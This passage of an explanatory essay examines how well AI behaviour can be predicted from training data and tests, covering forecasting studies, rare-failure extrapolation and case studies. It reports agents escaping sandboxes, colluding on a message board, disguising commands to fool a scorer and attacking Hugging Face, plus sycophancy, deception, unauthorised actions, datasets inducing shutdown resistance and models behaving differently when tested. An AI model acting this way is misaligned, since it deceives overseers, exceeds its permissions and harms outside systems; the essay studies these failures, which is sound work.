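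Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary chat data. Models trained on the remaining data did better on the multiple-choice questions in most cases. In simulated conversations with one of the models, however, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A forecaster trained on answers to multiple-choice questions may therefore be learning to predict those answers rather than a model's general behaviour.

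### Simulating the effect of a dataset

Another approach tries to imitate the effect of training inside the network. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run the original model on the candidate data and average its internal activity at each layer. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answers test questions:

new activity = old activity + k × average activity on the data.

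If the data carry a hidden tendency, the altered model should show it without any training. The researchers tested this on datasets that seemed harmless but were designed to instil a preference, such as one for pandas or Ronald Reagan. Neither a keyword search nor a reading by GPT-4o detected anything in these datasets. The table shows how often, in per cent, one 14-billion-parameter model named each favourite.

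| Favourite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are close. The Reagan forecast is in the right direction but misses nearly all of a very large change, and the New York City forecast is in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the anomaly and leave it for future work.

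Even the good forecasts are weakened by the fact that the researchers tried several values of k and reported the best result. In a separate check on the Reagan data, using four examples, the forecast was 15.6 per cent with k = 1, 17.6 per cent with k = 2 and zero with k = 3, where the model began to produce nonsense. Someone who did not yet know the outcome would have had no good way to choose among these forecasts.

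On safety, the method's forecasts were only slightly more accurate than a forecast of no change. The model gave unsafe answers to 40.75 per cent of test prompts before fine-tuning, and to between 41.85 and 47.85 per cent afterwards, depending on which of four datasets it was trained on. The method's forecasts missed by 4.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change. They also wrongly predicted that the two sets of instructions would make the model less safe than the two sets of code would. The method's clearest advantage is that it took between a tenth and about a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

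### Datasets designed to surprise

Ye and colleagues looked for datasets whose effects are hard to foresee. They chose eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed, and had a program search for ordinary-looking training data that would produce them. The search favoured datasets whose effects other language models failed to predict.

One of their search methods estimates the influence of each training example. Let Φ measure how much more likely the model is to give replies that show the behaviour than neutral ones. If an example with prompt x and reply y has weight w in a small training step, the step changes the parameters by r w ∇log p(y | x), and so changes Φ by approximately

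r w ∇Φ · ∇log p(y | x).

An example has a large influence if training on it moves the parameters in the direction that makes the behaviour more likely, whatever its content. The researchers trained one language model to write examples with high influence on another. Related methods, called data attribution, start with a trained model and identify the examples that produced its behaviour. The same kind of calculation can therefore explain a result or help to predict one. But the formula holds for a single small training step, and an example's influence can change as the parameters move, so researchers still have to check predictions against a full training run.

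The search produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each that made a model with 1.7 billion parameters show the target behaviour more often. In one, everyday questions and answers with no apparent connection to distress led the model to respond to criticism with repeated apologies. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned five other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 72 per cent of the datasets had a detectable effect on all five. Among the datasets that had fooled every model auditor, the share was 53 per cent. Surprising effects may therefore depend more than others on the details of the particular model.

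Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and predict which of the eight behaviours each would produce. The 21 participants who passed an attention check made 168 predictions. Many datasets increased several of the behaviours, so a random choice would have been right half the time. The participants were right 63 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 per cent.

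The comparison makes the language model look somewhat better than it was. When it failed to name the behaviour that a dataset was designed to cause, it usually predicted that the trained model would resist shutdown, which 67 per cent of the datasets caused. A forecaster who gave that answer every time, without reading any data, would have beaten the human experts. On the stricter task of naming the intended behaviour, the experts were right 21 per cent of the time and the language model 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing, so the language model did detect something in the data that the experts missed. Neither result shows how predictable the effects of ordinary datasets are, because the search selected these datasets partly for being hard to predict.

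Outside knowledge can also make a forecast worse. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could predict how the loss would change during the rest of a fine-tuning run. Claude Opus 5 did fairly well on one group of runs when it saw only the loss so far. When it also learned that the runs went through their data several times, it expected the fine-tuned models to memorise the data and predicted far too large a fall. Memorisation is a real effect, but knowing that a mechanism exists is not enough to predict how large its effect will be. In one run, the loss went from 0.625 to 0.526. Claude predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the full description. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 0.529 with the same information.

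Researchers have more past results to learn from when predicting a model's performance than when predicting its values. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses over 1,300 completed runs with different data and settings to predict how accurately a fine-tuned model will answer a broad test of knowledge. Nobody has a comparable record for values, as measured by how models behave in realistic situations.

### Whether the models in these studies are representative

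A common objection is that the fine-tuning in such experiments damages the models. Training on a few hundred examples of one narrow kind can make a model less coherent or worse at following instructions, so its strange replies may come from this damage instead of new values. A developer who mixes many kinds of data would not produce such a model. Hunter and colleagues cite a warning by Minder and colleagues that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training.

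Hunter and colleagues' results partly support the objection. When they fine-tuned their models on data designed to encourage no particular trait, the models' traits still shifted. In one model, these shifts were about half as large as the typical side effects of training for a trait. That model also drifted back towards its pretrained version whichever trait the researchers targeted, as if almost any fine-tuning undid part of the character its developers had given it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* likewise describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's earlier safety training.

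The frequent resistance to shutdown in Ye and colleagues' datasets may have a similarly ordinary cause. The original model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals. Almost any fine-tuning made it more likely to engage with them, and some of its answers then counted as resistance. This change matters to developers, but it is poor evidence that the model learned from the data to value its own survival.

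Damage to earlier training can't explain everything. Insecure code without an educational purpose made the models broadly misaligned, while secure code and insecure code with an educational purpose did not, even though all three should damage earlier training about equally. Training on a particular trait also moved that trait much further than neutral data did. Chen and colleagues counted a failure only if it exceeded the change from harmless fine-tuning, so general damage cannot account for what their forecaster predicted. Studies without a neutral comparison are harder to interpret.

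The data in these studies may also be unrepresentative. Ye and colleagues had a language model judge which datasets looked more like real training material. It judged the original insecure code far less realistic than a sample of data that developers had used, but many of Ye and colleagues' own datasets about as realistic as that sample. However, their datasets were synthetic and much smaller than a commercial developer's, their effects were often modest, and some effects did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training. Hunter and colleagues trained each model only once per trait and method, so the random seed may also have caused some of the side effects they found.

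At least one case was discovered in a released model rather than in an experiment. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a dataset meant to teach business skills, and later found that the data had made the model more dishonest. The examples looked ordinary, and nothing about them suggested a need to test for dishonesty. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the training of the next version, Claude Opus 4.8.

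## Predictions from testing, and what deployment showed

Developers mostly find out how a model will behave by testing it. A tester who can't interpret the weights or calculate the effects of training knows only what the model did in the situations tested, and has to infer what it will do in others. Regulators and customers are nearly always in this position, and so are developers for most questions about behaviour.

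The inference can fail because users put the model in situations unlike the tests. It can also fail when the situations are the same, because a model in heavy use gets so many requests that even very rare failures happen often.

### What past choices imply about new ones

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one. They assume that the agent has a world model (a set of beliefs about what causes what) and always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to those beliefs. They also assume that the agent's beliefs about the effects of each action are correct for the familiar environment. The observer sees the agent's actions and their results, and knows what counts as utility, but does not see the world model.

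In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The table gives the results in the training environment, as percentages of all patients who received each treatment.

| Result | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure, recovery | 20 | 40 |
| Good blood pressure, no recovery | 20 | 0 |
| Poor blood pressure, recovery | 20 | 20 |
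| Poor blood pressure, no recovery | 40 | 40 |

Treatment B cures 60 per cent of patients and A only 40, so a competent AI prefers B. Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. The training results don't show how the 60 per cent of patients who lacked good blood pressure would respond to either treatment once the drug had corrected it. One might still expect the AI to choose B, because everyone with good blood pressure recovered on it, but those patients had good blood pressure without the drug.

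The AI might believe that all of these patients would recover on A and none on B. It would then expect A to cure 80 per cent of all patients and B to cure 40, and would switch to A. Or it might have a world model in which B cures 80 per cent and A cures 20. Both models fit the table perfectly, so the observer can't tell which one the AI has.

The theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out an action. Suppose that the change sets some condition z for everyone, that each action either succeeds or fails, and that the agent knows nothing else about the individual case. The observer can then be sure that the agent will not choose A over B if

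P(z and success | B) + P(z and failure | A) > 1,

where both probabilities come from the familiar environment. In the example they add up to 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is too little. If 90 per cent of patients had had good blood pressure to begin with, and B had cured 80 per cent of them and A 40 per cent, the sum would be 0.72 + 0.54 = 1.26. Even if the AI believed that the remaining tenth would respond only to A, it would expect B to cure 72 per cent of all patients and A only 46. A guaranteed prediction therefore requires the new condition to have been common already in the old environment.

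Data from several environments can narrow the range of choices the agent might make. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no record of its behaviour rules out any action. Another theorem concerns fairness, which here means that the agent believes a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Every record of behaviour is compatible with this belief and with the belief that the groups would fare very differently, so nobody can establish from behaviour alone that an AI intends to be fair.

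The theorem's assumptions can be loosened somewhat. In the original example, the AI could believe that B is worse than A by up to 40 percentage points. If its beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, that limit rises from 40 to 55. If it pursues its own idea of health, which counts at least 90 per cent of the recovered patients as healthy, the limit rises from 40 to 64. But an observer who does not know how the AI's goal relates to the one that training rewarded cannot rule anything out. The theorem is therefore of little use to anyone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's doubts about inferring a model's goals from its training.

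However, the theorem treats every world model that fits the data as possible, however strange. Few doctors would expect a blood pressure drug to make treatment B useless for exactly the patients who previously did not need good blood pressure to be counted. The inductive bias of training may make such beliefs rare in AI systems too. An observer could reasonably predict much more than Bellot and colleagues show can be guaranteed.

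### Forecasting which cases will fail

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes treating predictability as a quality of an AI system in its own right. It defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key "validity indicators", such as performance and safety. Predicting these often makes more sense than predicting everything the system will do. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars with the same expected validity, 62.5 per cent, on roads that differ in how winding and how foggy they are. The cars fail in different places, and some are much easier to predict than others. The paper argues that, other things being equal, the more predictable cars are preferable.

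Suppose one car completes every trip in light fog and fails on every trip in thick fog, while another fails at random on 37.5 per cent of trips, regardless of conditions. The first car's owner can predict the outcome of each trip perfectly by looking out of the window, and can leave the car at home when it would fail. The second car's owner can do no better than forecast a 62.5 per cent chance of success for every trip, which gives an average squared error of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23.

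A forecaster of this kind learns from past tests which task features are associated with failure. It needs no access to the weights and can be far simpler than the system it predicts. Chen and colleagues' forecaster applies the same principle to fine-tuning datasets.

The method can use only features that varied in the tests. If all the test roads were dry, the results contain no information about ice. Similarly, a forecaster who had seen only the scores on familiar sentences would have missed the differences between McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT. It is also harder to know which features to record for language models than for cars, because nobody has a list of the ways requests can differ.

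### Failures too rare for tests to show

Suppose a model passes all of 3,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent and lower when p is higher. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. If the model passes all of n tests, the upper limit on its failure rate at the same confidence is about 3/n.

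Deployed language models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means a million daily failures.

The true rate may be well below this limit, and may even be zero. Someone who initially thought every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely would, after 3,000 clean tests, estimate the rate at about 0.03 per cent, or some 330,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about three billion clean tests. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. If they are 100 variations on each of 30 scenarios, and the model treats all variations of a scenario alike, they amount to only 30 tests, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent.

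ARC hopes to calculate the rates of very rare failures from the weights. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the test queries that came closest to causing a failure. A language model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that has produced only harmless replies may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers estimate this probability for every test query. Let p(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n,

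−log(−log p(n)) = a + b log n.

They fit a and b to the ten test queries with the highest probabilities and extend the line to larger n. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect such a line, because the largest values in many kinds of random sample follow one of a few patterns, but the pattern may not yet hold in a small test.

For example, suppose that p(100) is 10^-6 and p(1,000) is 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and according to the formula it shrinks by a third with every further factor of ten. This makes p(10,000) about 1 in 460 and p(100,000) about 1 in 60. A tester who had seen no query with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the harmful reply would thus forecast that 100,000 users' queries will include one with a chance of about 1 in 60.

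Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would get a particular harmful reply. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

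The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If nearly three-quarters of the forecasts were within one power of ten, the rest must typically have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000. Even so, such a forecast is far more informative than a count of zero failures, because a tester who sees no failures can't tell whether the model is close to failing.

In another experiment, the researchers gave one model up to 90,000 different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of the bad answer with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no tested prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not. A model's answers to such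 questions may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) develops a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query, then uses the test queries to forecast the risk of new ones. If a share F of queries has a risk below some threshold, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. When F is 99.9 per cent, for example, 5,000 new queries will almost certainly include at least one above the threshold. The paper reports that such forecasts can model the risk over unseen queries, but its trial was easy. It used 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each and set aside 70 per cent as "deployment", so the forecast covered little more than twice as many queries as the test.

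Both methods assume that users' queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that people may find new uses for it. The researchers also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but predicting behaviour over a billion uses from 1,000 test queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

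### When a model recognises a test

The methods above also assume that a model responds to a test as it would to the same request from a user. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it identifies a situation as real use, and it misidentifies one test in ten as real use. If it passes all 3,000 tests, only about 300 of them are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it recognises every test, the results put no limit on that rate. In the terms of Bellot and colleagues, the absence of testing is a new condition with zero probability in the familiar environment, so no number of further tests can rule anything out.

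IBM's experiments showed that training can produce models that behave safely only when a request looks like a test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in a later experiment on the same test, the model's tendency to compromise computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service. These also guide and restrict the model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recognising a test. But it shows that results from a bare test set-up can differ greatly from those in a product, and in this case the model looked worse in the bare set-up.

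Models can also interfere with the record that testers rely on. METR examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another. All the cases they saw were small in scale, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but people also read those transcripts and could be misled.

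These agents evidently knew they were in an evaluation, since they wrote at length about how the scorer might work, but they still attacked outside systems. Recognising a test therefore doesn't always make a model behave better, and it may lead the model to focus on whatever it thinks the test measures. A developer can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, but the model may recognise tests more often than that, because it can do so without mentioning it. None of these figures measures how often current models recognise a test without mentioning it.

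### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company expected a "fairly subtle update". Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results and launched the update.

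The rollout finished on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. After two days of monitoring, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

This failure was common, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed it. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before a launch, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trials measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattering answers, so one would expect a favourable result from either a better model or a more sycophantic one.

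The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Someone who knew about the added reward, and knew that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, could have predicted that the model would become more sycophantic. The size of the increase was harder to predict, because each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

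### Agents that broke out of a test

The Hugging Face incident began during an evaluation of how well several OpenAI models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI expected the agents to remain in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without access to the internet or to each other, and it had tested and validated this setup. It left out some of the safeguards it applies to public products because it wanted to learn what the models could do.

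Instead, the agents found ways to communicate through a shared internal service and then to reach the internet. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, gaining control of some of its servers and access to a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to the attack the next day.

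By then, the expectation that agents would be isolated had already proved wrong. During a training run on 12 May, an agent left a message for others, and in late May an internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't realise how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. The company later found that probing the computer system for hidden files and communicating without permission had both become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

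Some aspects of the incident were fairly predictable. Experiments on reward hacking had already shown that models will exploit a scoring system, and the agents were trying to learn more about the scorer. A forecaster could also have guessed which tasks would cause trouble. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 per cent of all the tasks, but 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

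The scale and the cooperation were much harder to foresee. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators lists five things she got wrong at first, even though she already knew the attack had happened. She had assumed a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers. In fact, they had found a way to work out the answers themselves. They wrongly believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to deceive the scorer. Agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

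Knowing the parameters would not have been enough to predict this, because each agent's input included the other agents' messages. For the same reason, testing agents singly cannot show what a thousand of them will do together. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. Others read the same board and refused to take part.

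OpenAI says that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. However, the company had improved its monitors for its review using what it learned from this incident, which weakens this evidence. METR's account also has limits. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and used AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read much of the more than a thousand very long transcripts.

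### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a model that could handle complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September it announced that it had shelved the release because of internal test results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not identify.

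Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that, despite the regression, the model had improved at finishing tasks instead of stopping short, and that OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression. The company's head of safety systems said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI had also named persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as a cause of the July attack, though that attack involved a different model.

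OpenAI had planned to release the model, which suggests that it expected the model to be fit for the public and that its knowledge of the training did not let it foresee the problem. Testing revealed the problem before any customer could encounter it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to block a launch over problems such as deception even when other measurements looked good, and its decision about Astra is consistent with that promise.

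Astra's tests supported a forecast that customers would encounter unacceptable deception and unauthorised actions. Nobody can check whether the forecast was correct, because OpenAI acted on it. Given the hundredfold difference between test and product settings in the July experiment, Astra's rate of misconduct in use could have been higher or lower than in its tests.

### Why known surprises give no failure rate

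Counting such cases cannot show how often predictions about AI systems fail, because the cases became public for being surprising. Suppose one developer is wrong about 10 of every 1,000 behaviours it predicts and another about 200, and journalists report the three most striking errors of each. Readers will see three failures from each developer, although the second is wrong twenty times as often.

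No one knows how many predictions to count either, because most are never written down. A developer might ship an update, for example, on the unstated assumption that nothing important has changed. The success rate also depends on how broad or detailed the predictions are. For the July evaluation, a prediction that agents would try to cheat would have been right, but one that they would stay in their sandboxes was wrong.

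A narrower count still doesn't give a reliable failure rate. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in about a year. If the withdrawn update was one of them, the observed failure rate was one in five. But with only five updates, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.5 to 72 per cent, assuming the updates are independent. The other four may also have had unwanted effects that nobody noticed or that the company judged too small to mention.

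All three cases come from one company, partly because it published unusually detailed accounts of two of them. A developer that investigates and reports its failures will seem less able to predict its models' behaviour than one that stays silent. METR writes that it was conscious of a related risk, that of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

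To estimate how often predictions fail, developers would have to record specific forecasts before each release and later publish the outcome of every forecast. They would also have to check forecasts of good and bad behaviour equally carefully for errors. For models they hold back, they could at least run further tests under realistic conditions to see whether the predicted bad behaviour occurs.
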